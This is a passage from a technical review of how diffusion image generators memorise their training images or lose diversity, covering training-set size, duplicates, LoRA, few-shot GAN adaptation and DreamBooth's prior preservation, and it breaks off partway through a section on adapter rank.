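Image quality, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), levelled off after about 100,000 training steps regardless of the size of the training set. The share of copies stayed at zero until about 300 steps per training image and then climbed. With 1,000 images, copying therefore starts at about 300,000 steps, so the model generates good new faces for about 200,000 steps before it starts to copy. With about 330 images, copying starts just as quality levels off, and with fewer, the model starts copying before its pictures are good.

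| Training images | Copying starts at about | Window for good new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 38,000 steps | none |
| 330 | 100,000 steps | none |
| 1,000 | 300,000 steps | 200,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 3 million steps | 2.9 million steps |

These figures apply the 300-step rule, which may fail for the largest sets. Under the rule, copying should start near 9.8 million steps with 32,768 images, but the loss on unseen faces was still close to the training loss after 11 million. A network of 4 million parameters may be too small to represent the empirical score of so many faces, in which case it would not copy them all however long it trained.

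During training, a model produces good pictures before it produces copies because of the shape of the empirical score. When there is little noise, D(x) switches abruptly from one training image to another as x moves between them. Neural networks tend to learn the gradual parts of a function first. Here the gradual part is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, while the abrupt part depends on the particular training images.

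In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found direct evidence for this order. They trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 CelebA images and gave both the same starting noise. The models generated nearly identical pictures until they began copying their training images, after which their pictures diverged.

Bonnaire and colleagues also derived the two timescales mathematically for a much simpler network with a fixed random first layer and a trainable second layer. Its learning speeds fall into two separate groups. The network learns properties of the whole population at the fast speeds, which don't depend on the number of training images. Fitting the individual images happens at the slow speeds and takes time proportional to their number.

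### Repetition, model size and early stopping

In the main experiments, each training step used a batch of up to 512 images, and copying started at 300 steps per training image. By then the model had seen each image about 150,000 times, whether the set had 1,000 images or 10,000. If these were the only results, the number of repetitions would explain when copying starts.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation by using the entire training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every model had seen each of its images equally often. Copying still started later for larger sets, in proportion to their size. If repetition were the cause, it would have started at the same step for every set. They conclude that the number of images changes the function the network has to fit, and that a larger set takes longer to fit exactly.

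Larger networks produce good pictures sooner, but they also start copying sooner. When Bonnaire and colleagues doubled the width of the network, both happened in about half as many training steps. Because both sped up by about the same factor, the number of training images at which the window between them closes hardly changed between 1 million and 16 million parameters.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of vehicles and animals, using training sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. With larger training sets, copying started later and spread more slowly. Larger networks copied sooner but reached a higher quality first. They argue that early stopping, together with a delay proportional to the size of the training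 set, largely explains why big commercial image models don't copy more, because any affordable amount of training ends inside the window before copying begins.

Someone who fine-tunes on a small set has no such safety margin and must decide when to stop. The usual quality scores don't help with that decision. Marion and Wu found that FID was nearly the same whether computed against the training images or unseen ones, even as a model went from generating new pictures to copying. Copies of a representative sample look, as a group, much like the population. On CIFAR-10 the scores also improved, worsened and then improved again, so a worsening score doesn't prove that training has passed its best point. Marion and Wu did not see this reversal in similar experiments on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

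The loss on held-out images is a better warning sign. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, it began to rise some time before copies appeared, but a rising loss doesn't prove that a model is copying.

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised, very wide network and describes a phase between good generalisation and copying, in which the network fits the training images through sharp local corrections around each one. The generation process doesn't reach these corrections, so the outputs aren't copies, even though the network's predictions for unseen images have become poor. This network can only learn a bell-shaped approximation to the data, so real image generators may behave differently. Comparing outputs with their nearest training images remains the most direct test for copying.

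### Starting from a pre-trained model

*On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that most research on copying by diffusion models has concerned models trained from scratch. Some of that research's conclusions must also hold for fine-tuning. The formula for D(x) contains only the training images and the noise level, so the same function minimises the loss on a fine-tuning set wherever training began. Pretraining on millions of other images doesn't change that function, although it may change how long the model takes to reach it. A low-rank adapter may be unable to represent it.

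The proportional delay also seems to occur in fine-tuning. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on part of LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and report the same overfitting and the same linear growth of the delay with the size of the training set.

These step counts don't carry over to fine-tuning. A new network needs 100,000 steps largely because it has to learn what a face looks like, which a base model has already learned. Good pictures in the new style could therefore appear much sooner, and there might still be a window before copying starts with fewer than 330 training images. Bonnaire and colleagues also used a basic optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. When they switched to Adam, which most developers use, they still found two separate timescales, but both were far fewer steps long.

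*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) studies copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after fine-tuning on 2,500 captioned photographs for 500 passes through the set, far fewer than the 150,000 passes in the CelebA experiments. The gap can't be attributed to the pre-trained start alone, because the experiments also differ in optimiser, network, image size and prompting. Still, it means that "300 steps per image" is not a safe rule for fine-tuning.

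### Images with few neighbours

The total number of training images describes the dataset as a whole, but a single model can copy some images and generate new pictures in other regions of image space. Merger and Goldt (2026) propose in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* that copying in any region depends on how many training images lie nearby.

They start from the probability p(x) that a random image from the target distribution falls within a fixed distance of the picture x. A training set of P images then has P·p(x) images near x on average. For pictures with very many pixels, they prove that an idealised version of the model changes abruptly at the point where this number passes 1:

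- If P·p(x) is far below 1, any probability that the model gives to the region sits in isolated peaks on single training images, so it copies.
- If P·p(x) is far above 1, the peaks of many training images overlap, and the model can generate pictures that lie between them.

Suppose the furniture catalogue has 100 chairs, 70 in the main style and 10 in each of the other three. If chairs vary equally within each style, a chair in a minor style has about a seventh as many close neighbours as one in the main style. The model should therefore still copy chairs in the minor styles after it has begun to generate new ones in the main style.

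Merger and Goldt tested the idea by training models from scratch on subsets of CIFAR-10. For each training image, they measured the average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They then measured how often the model copied that image, using much the same ratio test as Bonnaire and colleagues. The model was most likely to copy isolated images. As the training sets grew, copying disappeared first in crowded regions and last in sparse ones. The same calculation on real photographs that the model had never seen showed almost no such pattern, so the spacing of the images alone doesn't explain the result. However, the change was gradual, while in the theory it is abrupt.

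By the same reasoning, a model should copy a varied class of images more than a uniform one. On CIFAR-10, the models copied photographs of aeroplanes and ships less than photographs of cars and trucks. The aeroplane and ship photographs resemble one another more, probably because so many have a blue background. On CelebA, portraits of people in hats were more varied than the others, and the models copied them more. When Merger and Goldt mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits, which are simpler and more uniform, the models copied the digits less.

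These comparisons support the theory but don't isolate variety. Truck and ship images differ in more than how closely the images within each class resemble each other, and the researchers used the existing classes unchanged. They also measured distance in pixels, while Stable Diffusion works on compressed versions of images, which may have different nearest neighbours. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) argues that models are more likely to memorise typical images, which is hard to reconcile with isolated images being memorised more.

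If local coverage does matter, adding variety without adding images makes it harder for the model to generalise. A hundred drawings in one style lie close together and give the model material for new drawings of the same kind, whereas a hundred drawings in twenty styles provide only five examples of each. A similar problem occurs in language models, where Skobelev and colleagues found that a more varied target needs more examples to match its diversity. The uniform set has a narrower target, however, so the model's drawings can be original in every detail and still all look alike.

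Merger and Goldt suggest that a prompt further reduces the data by restricting which training images influence the output, which leaves fewer neighbours. If every picture in a fine-tuning set has its own detailed caption, typing one of those captions may in effect restrict the model to a single training image.

### Ten, fifty and more microscope images

*Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* reports one of the clearer tests of how training set size affects fine-tuning. The researchers adapted Stable Diffusion 2 to fluorescence images of breast cancer cells in four ways. Full fine-tuning changed every weight, and a second method changed only the attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other and to the prompt. The other two were LoRA and SVDiff, which splits each weight matrix into fixed directions and adjusts only the strength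 of each.

For each set size, they trained two models on separate sets of images and gave both the same starting noise. If the models have learned the population, their pictures should resemble each other but no particular training image, whereas if they have memorised, each model's pictures should resemble its own training images. Using both comparisons is sensible when all images look somewhat alike, because two models could produce similar pictures simply by drawing the same average cell.

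With ten training images, all four methods copied them. With 50, LoRA and SVDiff began to generalise: the two models' pictures grew more alike and less like the nearest training images. Full fine-tuning and attention fine-tuning still struggled to generalise as the number of images increased. The researchers noticed no significant difference in picture quality between the methods, so checking quality alone would not have revealed the copying. They chose LoRA for the rest of the study, with about 100 images per experimental condition, and the models reproduced known effects of drugs and mutations on cells.

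The result fits the idea that a model trained on a small set starts copying after few steps, but it doesn't show why LoRA and SVDiff did better. They might be unable to represent the empirical score of 50 images, or they might approach it more slowly and start copying later. Measuring the share of copies throughout training would separate the two explanations, because only a slower method would eventually copy. The boundary of 50 images also comes from only one kind of picture, cells on a dark background. These images probably resemble each other more than an illustrator's drawings do, so the drawings might need a larger set.

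### One adapter per image

Kim, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*, took the opposite approach and made the model memorise on purpose. They wanted to generate training pictures for image classifiers from a few real photographs of each class. Earlier methods trained one adapter on all the photographs of a class, which tended to capture what the photographs shared and miss details that appeared in only one, such as the back of a car. Kim and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter of rank 2 on each photograph until it reproduced that photograph, and then combined two adapters from the same class:

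W = W₀ + λ·ΔWᵢ + (1 − λ)·ΔWⱼ

Here ΔWᵢ and ΔWⱼ are the changes that the two adapters make to the base weights W₀. If λ is 1, the model reproduces photograph i. If λ is 0.5, it generates new pictures that share features of photographs i and j. Sixteen photographs give 120 pairs, so a small set can supply many combinations.

To see how useful the pictures were, the team trained a new classifier only on generated images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on real photographs. The table gives its accuracy with 16 real photographs per class.

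| Weights of the adapters | 50,000 generated images | 500,000 generated images |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter alone | 22.4% | 30.9% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 29.0% | 45.4% |
| Three adapters, one third each | 28.5% | 44.1% |

Generating ten times as many pictures from single adapters added 8.5 percentage points, while combining adapters in equal pairs added 16.4. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of diversity in the single-adapter pictures, since extra near-copies do little to improve a classifier. Combining three adapters was no better than combining two and introduced visible flaws.

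Generating more images also helped more when there were more real photographs to start from. In a test with CLIP, a pre-trained model that links images and text, 16 and 64 photographs per class gave the same accuracy, 71.0%, after training on 50,000 generated images. With a million generated images, accuracy reached 72.2% from 16 photographs and 73.2% from 64. The larger set evidently held more variety, but this improved accuracy only when the team generated enough images from it.

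Classifier accuracy depends on both variety and correct content, so Kim and colleagues also measured these separately. They estimated diversity from the spread of image features within each class, and recognisability from how well an existing classifier could identify the pictures. Classes with more diverse pictures tended to be less recognisable, whichever method generated them. LoFT's pictures were easier to recognise than those from the base model with only a prompt, but less diverse overall. There were exceptions, such as acoustic guitars, for which LoFT scored higher on both measures than a plain prompt with the class name.

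Part of this loss of diversity may be harmless, because the base model sometimes drew other things related to hours when asked for an hourglass. But Kim and colleagues warn that if the photographs are biased or unrepresentative, the generated pictures may not reflect the diversity of the class.

### When more data does not restore variety

Much larger datasets don't necessarily prevent a loss of diversity. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve the lettering that Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) draws on signs and book covers. They identified three of the model's 70 cross-attention layers (the layers through which the prompt influences the picture) as the ones that control lettering, then compared LoRA on those three with LoRA on all 70.

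With about 74,000 training images, both versions learned to write better at first. After 20 passes through the data, the version with adapters in all 70 layers began to overfit, and its recall fell sharply. It could also no longer draw pictures that matched the prompt. The three-layer version kept improving, with little change in recall.

The team then varied the dataset size from 20,000 to 200,000 images, training for 12,000 steps with 512 images per step. The model saw each image about 31 times with 200,000 images, compared with about 307 times with 20,000. Recall in the 70-layer version collapsed in much the same way at both sizes.

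This doesn't contradict the findings on copying, because the recall score measures how much of the base model's variety remains after fine-tuning. Staniszewski and colleagues computed it against pictures that SDXL had generated before fine-tuning, not against the fine-tuning images. A model that matched the new dataset perfectly could therefore still score badly, however large that dataset was. The experiment did not test whether the model copied its training images or covered their full range.

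Even so, the collapse was more than intended narrowing. The 70-layer version trained on 200,000 images still rendered text less well than the three-layer version trained on 20,000, so its loss of variety did not bring better text rendering. The captions may have contributed to the collapse. Each consisted only of "An image with text saying" followed by the words in the picture. Training all 70 layers on such captions could weaken the connection between the rest of a prompt and the picture, though the team did not test this.

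The choice of layers mattered as well as their number. Training other groups of three layers improved the lettering much less, and in some cases made it worse than in the original SDXL.

### Duplicated images

Repeating a few images makes a dataset less varied. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* added 50 chosen images, each repeated 50 times, to LoRA training sets such as a collection of about 800 Pokémon pictures. The researchers then used the copy-detection score SSCD to compare the generated pictures with the repeated images. In each table cell, the first figure is the average score with the duplicates, and the second is the score when the researchers removed the duplicates before training.

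| Dataset | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 0.76 → 0.65 | 0.74 → 0.63 |
| CelebA-HQ portraits | 0.93 → 0.53 | 0.84 → 0.56 |
| LAION-Art | 0.83 → 0.71 | 0.79 → 0.73 |

Removing duplicates lowered the score in all six cases, by between 0.06 (art) and 0.40 (portraits). In four cases the average stayed above 0.6, the level at which Marion and Wu count a single picture as a copy. Pictures in a uniform style may score fairly high without being copies, so these averages don't prove that copying continued.

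This is compatible with the finding that repetition doesn't cause the delay in copying, because Bonnaire and colleagues changed how often a model saw every image, while duplicates change the balance between images. An image that appears 50 times contributes 50 equal terms to the sum in D(x), so it has 50 times the weight of a single copy, and generated pictures are more likely to be copies of it.

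Duplicates also reduce variety more than the number of different pictures suggests. If the repeated images are added to the 800 Pokémon pictures, the set has 3,300 entries, and 2,500 of them show the same 50 images. The set contains 850 different pictures, but its effective size, calculated from the collision probability, is only about 87. Duplicates can also distort the test that compares the two nearest training images, because a generated copy of a duplicated picture is equally close to both.

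The duplicate experiment doesn't isolate variety either, since removing the duplicates also shrinks the dataset. Few experiments separate the two factors, and none of the fine-tuning studies above varies only how different the images are while keeping their number fixed. A direct test could fine-tune two copies of the same base model for the same number of steps, one on 100 drawings in a single style and the other on 25 drawings in each of four styles. Merger and Goldt's theory predicts more copying from the four-style set.

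## Experiments that adapt an image generator to a handful of pictures

A model trained on ten pictures or fewer can start copying them after very little training. To delay this, researchers add terms to the training objective that keep the model similar to the original in some respect. In work on GANs, mostly from 2020 to 2023, researchers tried to make a generator of face photographs produce sketches or paintings that still showed many different people. Since 2022, much of the work has involved teaching a text-to-image diffusion model a single subject, such as someone's dog. The dog should look the same in every picture, so only its pose and surroundings need to vary.

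### Four ways to adapt a face generator

The GAN experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they tracked the loss of diversity during training. Zhao and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and fine-tuned it on ten sketches, ten pictures of babies or ten of people in sunglasses. They trained for 3,000 steps with four pictures per step, so they used each picture about 1,200 times. They compared several existing methods and then added one of their own.

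Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary GAN training on the ten pictures, with no term that ties the new generator to the original one.

Elastic weight consolidation limits how far important weights can move. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-shot Image Generation with Elastic Weight Consolidation*, began with a case in which data were plentiful, turning a face generator into an emoji generator with about 80,000 emoji. The weights in the last layer changed least, which suggested that a generator adapting to only a few pictures should preserve them. To estimate the importance of each weight, they used its Fisher information F. This measures how sharply the likelihood of the model's own images changes around the weight's current value. A GAN doesn't compute a likelihood, so they substituted the output of a frozen discriminator. The last layer again stood out, with much higher F than the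 others. Their training objective is

L = L(GAN) + λ · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the original value of weight i, θᵢ is its new value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two weights both move by 0.1 and their importances are 100 and 1, they add 1 and 0.01 to the sum. Without the penalty, the weights moved far from their original values within a few hundred steps and the generator produced near-copies. With it, the movement levelled off. The adapted generator still forgets how to draw photographs of faces. The aim is only to keep the range of poses and expressions that it learned from them.

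Cross-domain correspondence, the method of Ojha and colleagues, lets the weights change freely but preserves how similar the generated images are to one another. It feeds the same batch of random noise into the original and adapted generators. In each generator, it uses internal activations to compute each image's similarity to every other image in the batch, then turns these similarities into probabilities with a softmax. It adds the KL divergence between the adapted generator's probabilities and the original's to the training loss.

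Suppose the original generator draws three faces, and the first has a similarity of 0.8 to the second and 0.2 to the third. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 65% and 35%. If the adapted generator draws the first two faces identically, their similarity rises to 1 and the probabilities become 69% and 31%. The KL divergence is only about 0.004, so the term needs a large multiplier to have much effect. Ojha and colleagues found that 1,000 to 10,000 worked well.

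They also relaxed the demand for realism. Their discriminator judges the whole image only when the generator's input noise is close to one of ten fixed points. Otherwise it judges small patches, so the image needs the right texture but not the layout of a training picture. When they removed the similarity term in a test on caricatures, the faces had much the same head shape and hair. When the discriminator always judged whole images, the same blue hat kept appearing. When it judged only patches, the faces were more varied but of lower quality.

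Zhao and colleagues' own method, a contrastive loss, compares each adapted image directly with the original generator's images. For noise zᵢ, the loss is

−log [f(i, i) / Σⱼ f(i, j)], where f(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) / 0.07)

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between the adapted image from zᵢ and the original image from zⱼ. If an adapted image has a similarity of 0.8 to its own counterpart and 0.6 to three others, the loss is 0.16. If it is equally similar to all four, as it would be after a complete collapse, the loss is log 4, or 1.39. A companion loss uses the discriminator's features and also pushes generated images away from the ten training pictures, which directly penalises copying.

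### Similar realism, different rates of narrowing

Every 3,000-step run lost diversity, but at very different rates. Plain fine-tuning lost it almost at once, and the contrastive loss slowed the decline most. All the methods eventually reached similar realism, although the terms that preserve diversity delayed this, most noticeably for the baby pictures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best method is the one that has lost the least diversity by the time realism stops improving. They found the same pattern with five training pictures and with one.

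For three other sets, they measured diversity with intra-LPIPS, the average distance between generated images that resemble the same training picture.

| Method | Portraits by Otto Dix | Haunted houses | Abandoned cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Cross-domain correspondence | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

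Elastic weight consolidation did worse than plain fine-tuning on the cars. The contrastive loss beat cross-domain correspondence by only 0.01 to 0.03, no more than the standard deviations reported for cross-domain correspondence. Outputs can also look like copies when scores are well above zero. Ojha and colleagues measured 0.41 for plain fine-tuning on portraits by Modigliani, but Zhao and colleagues describe plain fine-tuning's results on those portraits as replicas.

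The methods seemed similarly realistic according to a classifier, but when Zhao and colleagues gave it face photographs converted to greyscale, it assigned them a 0.73 probability of being sketches. Colour alone therefore accounts for much of the score, and two generators with similar scores may not produce equally good sketches. FID, for which lower is better, separated the methods more clearly on sketches: 38 for the contrastive loss, 46 for cross-domain correspondence, 53 for plain fine-tuning and 71 for elastic weight consolidation. However, FID combines realism with diversity, so it can't show whether the methods are equally realistic.

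### When the original variety does not suit the target

All three additions use the variety of the original generator's images as a guide to what the new generator should produce. This is reasonable when the original generates photographs of faces and the target is sketches of faces, since both should vary in pose, hair and expression, but less so when the two domains have different shapes.

*Smoothness Similarity Regularization for Few-Shot GAN Adaptation* (Sushko, Wang and Gall, 2023) adapted a generator trained on churches to ten pictures of shells. Plain fine-tuning became unstable and scored 0.22 on intra-LPIPS, a measure of diversity. Cross-domain correspondence scored 0.48, but many of its shells were shaped like churches. This variety raised its score even though it came from the original church images.

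Their alternative preserves only the way an image changes when the noise changes slightly. A small change in the noise that moves or enlarges a church can also move or enlarge a shell. The method penalises differences in how strongly the two generators' internal features respond to such changes. It also computes the discriminator's loss at several layers to cover both texture and shape. On the shells, this raised intra-LPIPS to 0.53 and lowered FID to 141, compared with 188 for cross-domain correspondence. For pairs with similar shapes, such as faces and sketches, it did about as well as the earlier methods.

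### DreamBooth

Text-to-image models made it possible to learn a single subject and then place it in new scenes by changing the prompt. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned all layers of a diffusion model, mainly Google's Imagen, on three to five pictures of one object or pet.

Every training caption combines a rare identifier with a class noun, as in "a sks dog". The class noun lets the model use what it has already learned about how dogs stand, move and look from behind, while the identifier marks the individual dog. Ordinary words such as "unique" make poor identifiers because the model first has to unlearn their meaning. Long random strings are also poor identifiers, because the text encoder may split them into single letters that have strong associations of their own. Ruiz and colleagues therefore looked for short tokens that rarely occur.

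The class noun strongly affects how closely generated pictures resemble the subject. Ruiz and colleagues tested this on five subjects, using features from the image network DINO to measure the similarity between generated and real pictures. Similarity was 0.74 with the right noun, 0.45 with a wrong one and 0.30 with none. A model trained on pictures of a backpack under the noun "can" sometimes generated cylindrical backpacks.

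Because every training caption links this particular dog to the word "dog", the model may begin to draw it whenever anyone asks for a dog, and lose the ability to draw other dogs. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift, a term from research on language models that gradually lose their knowledge of language during fine-tuning. They also warn that the subject may keep appearing in the poses and from the angles of the training pictures, especially after long training.

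Their answer to both problems is prior preservation. Before fine-tuning, the base model generates about 1,000 pictures from a prompt such as "a dog". Fine-tuning then minimises the average of

w·‖x̂(a·x + σ·ε, c) − x‖² + λ·w′·‖x̂(a′·x′ + σ′·ε′, c′) − x′‖²

The first term is the usual diffusion loss, where x is a picture of the subject, x̂ is the network's estimate of x from a noisy version and the caption c ("a sks dog"), and w weights each noise level.

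The second term is the same calculation for a picture x′ that the base model generated and the caption c′, "a dog". It penalises the network if it can no longer reconstruct ordinary dogs from that caption. The factor λ weights this term, and Ruiz and colleagues used λ = 1 for about 1,000 training steps.

### How much prior preservation protects

To test the second term, Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen on 15 subjects with and without it.

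| Measure | With prior preservation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of the subject's pictures for one prompt (LPIPS) | 0.391 | 0.371 |
| Resemblance of other class members to the subject (DINO) | 0.493 | 0.664 |
| Subject fidelity (DINO) | 0.684 | 0.712 |

Prior preservation benefits the class much more than it benefits diversity. Without it, a dog meant to be random resembled the training dog almost as much as pictures meant to show that dog did (0.664 against 0.712). With it, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.19. Fidelity fell by 0.028, a small drop given that Ruiz and colleagues treat differences of around 0.1 as noticeable to users. The table has no row for the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining resemblance is common to any two dogs.

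Diversity rose by only 0.02, or about 5%, and the comparison has no error margins. A small effect makes sense, because the second term trains the model on the prompt "a dog" and can influence its output for "a sks dog" only through weights that the two prompts share. LPIPS also can't distinguish a wanted change of pose from an unwanted change in the dog's markings. Ruiz and colleagues show example pictures in which the dog takes more varied poses with prior preservation, but their measurements support prior preservation mainly as a protection against language drift. It also did not eliminate copying. When a prompt described a setting like that of the training pictures, the model sometimes returned an image close to one of them.

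### The cost of class pictures

Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2024), in *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models*, object that generating 1,000 class pictures can take longer than the fine-tuning, doubling or tripling the total time. They also found that, on some datasets, prior preservation made pictures of ordinary class members visibly worse, with blurred cats as an example. One possible reason is that the second term trains the model on its own output, including any flaws. Because the set of class pictures is finite, a model can also reach the lowest possible loss on this term by copying them.

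Their alternative drops the second term. For 100 steps they train only the numbers that represent a new word, so that it roughly describes the subject. They then freeze the word and fine-tune the diffusion model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 this method gave its best results after 200 or 400 steps, compared with 400 to 800 for DreamBooth, and the subject looked more like the original pictures. But they chose the training step at which the outputs best matched the training pictures, which favours fidelity over variety. Fewer steps should reduce language drift, but their scores don't test this because they measure only the subject and not its class.

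Developers can reduce the burden of using class pictures in simple ways. Ruiz and colleagues say that fewer than 1,000 can be enough, and *Noise Consistency Regularization for Improved Subject-Driven Image Synthesis* (2025) gives 100 to 200 as a typical number. A developer can also reuse one set of dog pictures when fine-tuning on different dogs. A more basic objection is that pictures of dogs protect only what the model has learned about dogs, and neither using fewer pictures nor reusing them addresses this.

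Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Preserve and Personalize*, illustrate this objection with a toy diffusion model that generates points on a plane in five separate clusters, which they fine-tuned on a sixth. Plain fine-tuning did not preserve the original five clusters. Prior preservation on one of the five partly preserved that cluster but not the other four. A text-to-image model shares far more structure between concepts than this toy model, so the size of the effect has to be measured on real models.

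### Damage to unrelated concepts

Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, used DreamBooth with prior preservation to fine-tune ten models, each on five pictures of one concept, such as a lamp, a cat or a waterfall. They then used each model to classify photographs of unrelated things. They added noise to a photograph, had the model predict that noise once for each candidate class name, and took the name that gave the smallest error as the model's answer. If fine-tuning has damaged the concept "vacuum cleaner", that name no longer helps the model predict the noise in a photograph of one.

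The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the largest fall for any single class in brackets.

| Test set | Base model | DreamBooth | DreamBooth with drift correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6 | 75.9 (32) | 81.0 (14) |
| Pets | 86.9 | 82.6 (36) | 86.6 (17) |
| Food | 71.1 | 65.5 (56) | 69.1 (44) |
| Flowers | 50.0 | 46.6 (64) | 49.3 (42) |

Fine-tuning on five pictures was enough to reduce average accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on these sets, even with prior preservation. The largest falls are harder to interpret, because the worst result among many classes will look bad partly by chance. Limiting the fine-tuning to a few weights did not prevent the damage, since accuracy still fell by 66 points on the worst flower class with Custom Diffusion, which changes only part of the cross-attention layers.

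The drift correction in the last column changes one detail of prior preservation. The model still trains on class pictures, but instead of predicting the noise that was really added, it has to match the base model's prediction of that noise:

λ·w′·‖ε(base model) − ε(tuned model)‖

This term is zero at the start of training and grows only if the tuned model's predictions move away from the base model's, so it does not reward memorising the class pictures. In the experiments it recovered most of the lost average accuracy, although accuracy still fell sharply in individual classes. Subject fidelity did not fall (0.428 with the correction, 0.424 without). The correction used only pictures from the subject's own class but also protected unrelated concepts, so the limitation in the toy experiment doesn't apply to every method based on class pictures.

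Changes in appearance were also common. After the model had learned a lighthouse or a bicycle, the same prompt and seed could give a different make of car, background or colours. Concepts close to the trained one changed more than distant ones. In a study, 24 participants preferred pictures from the corrected models over the uncorrected ones 66% of the time.

Kim, Park and Kim instead penalise changes to the weights, adding λ·Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)² to the loss on the subject's pictures. This is elastic weight consolidation with every weight given equal importance, and it needs no class pictures. They prove that the distance between the old and new output distributions is at most proportional to how far the weights move, provided that the network's predictions change smoothly with its weights. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so it can't be used to calculate how much movement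 is safe.

In tests on 30 subjects, replacing prior preservation with the penalty cut total training time by more than half. Subject fidelity rose in all seven combinations of base model and fine-tuning method, but the match between picture and prompt fell in three of them. For DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5, fidelity rose from 0.603 to 0.639 and prompt match from 0.279 to 0.298. A stronger penalty improved prompt match but lost details of the subject, while a weaker one brought back pictures that imitated the training set. These scores don't directly measure diversity or damage to other concepts.

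### Results on newer models

*DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search for hidden damage on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and 3.5 with a different test. The tuned model generated 240 pictures of each class, and their average embedding served as the class's prototype. The test then assigned each real photograph to the class with the nearest prototype. Average accuracy barely changed after DreamBooth, whereas it fell in the 2024 study. On flowers, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 2.9 points and Stable Diffusion 3.5 lost 0.2.

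The tests differ enough to explain at least part of the contrast. An average over 240 pictures can stay in the right place even if many of the pictures have changed, whereas the earlier test depended on the model's predictions for each photograph. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations on flowers of 12.2 and 10.7 points for the same two models. A spread that wide around an average near zero must include gains as well as losses, though the team sees it as a sign of severe damage to a few classes.

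The comparison of pictures from 10,000 user prompts provides better evidence of change because it has a control. In two runs of the base model with different seeds, visual concepts appeared about equally often. In most of the tuned models, some concepts became much more or much less common. FID between the base and tuned models' pictures stayed low throughout, so a developer who checked only FID would have missed the shift.

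DriftScope is a tool that searches for the words whose effect on the picture changed most after fine-tuning. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 was fine-tuned on pictures of a dog, the tool listed "bible", "dragon" and "devil". This list is weak evidence of damage to those words in particular, because the average similarity between pictures before and after fine-tuning was 0.81 for both the words ranked as most changed and those ranked as least changed. The tool separated the two groups slightly better on the older models.

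Many recent systems avoid fine-tuning for each subject. *Stencil* (2025) divides methods into those that fine-tune the model on a few reference pictures and those that use an encoder, a separate network that passes information about the subject to an unchanged base model. Fine-tuning tends to reproduce the subject more faithfully, but it requires a lot of computation for large models and can degrade their existing capabilities. For FLUX, a more recent text-to-image model, EasyControl and OminiControl add LoRA modules designed to work for any subject. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) reports that such methods often miss the details that distinguish one member of a class from another, so faithful results still require fine-tuning on the individual subject.

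When developers do fine-tune, prior preservation is still a common reference point. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents DreamBooth's two-part loss. *APT* (2025) instead keeps the cross-attention maps, which link words to parts of the picture, close to their original state, and adjusts training as overfitting develops. *ReGain* (2026) leaves prior preservation out of its main experiments because adding it in a test on one dog did not remove the distortion being studied.

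Adding several subjects to one model can cause a further form of forgetting, in which each new subject alters the earlier ones. *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation* (2026) compared four ways of adding concepts one after another. With the method that caused the most forgetting, an earlier concept's appearance drifted as the model learned later ones, while the best method left it almost unchanged.

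The choice of pictures also affects what the model associates with the identifier. Ulusan and Kiefer (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance*, fine-tuned a version of SDXL on portraits of ten people, with 3 to 15 photographs each. When they altered the photographs to add variety, the model often learned the alterations as part of the person. Shifted colours reappeared in the generated portraits, and patterned backgrounds drew the model's training away from the face. Realistic synthetic portraits in varied settings worked better, but only if no single setting made up more than about a quarter of the dataset. When too many pictures showed someone in a library, the model associated the identifier with the library as well and could no longer place that person anywhere else. Ulusan and Kiefer accepted some loss of diversity because their users cared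 most about whether the face was right.

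## Experiments that vary adapter rank and adapter weight

LoRA offers two more ways to control how far a model moves from its base. A developer can train a smaller adapter, and a user can weaken the finished adapter when generating pictures. Researchers have tested both on image generators, mostly with adapters for a single subject or style. LoRA software has three settings related to these choices, and users often confuse them.

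### Rank, training scale and adapter weight

| Setting | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter rank, r | Fixed before training | Limits how many independent directions the change can have |
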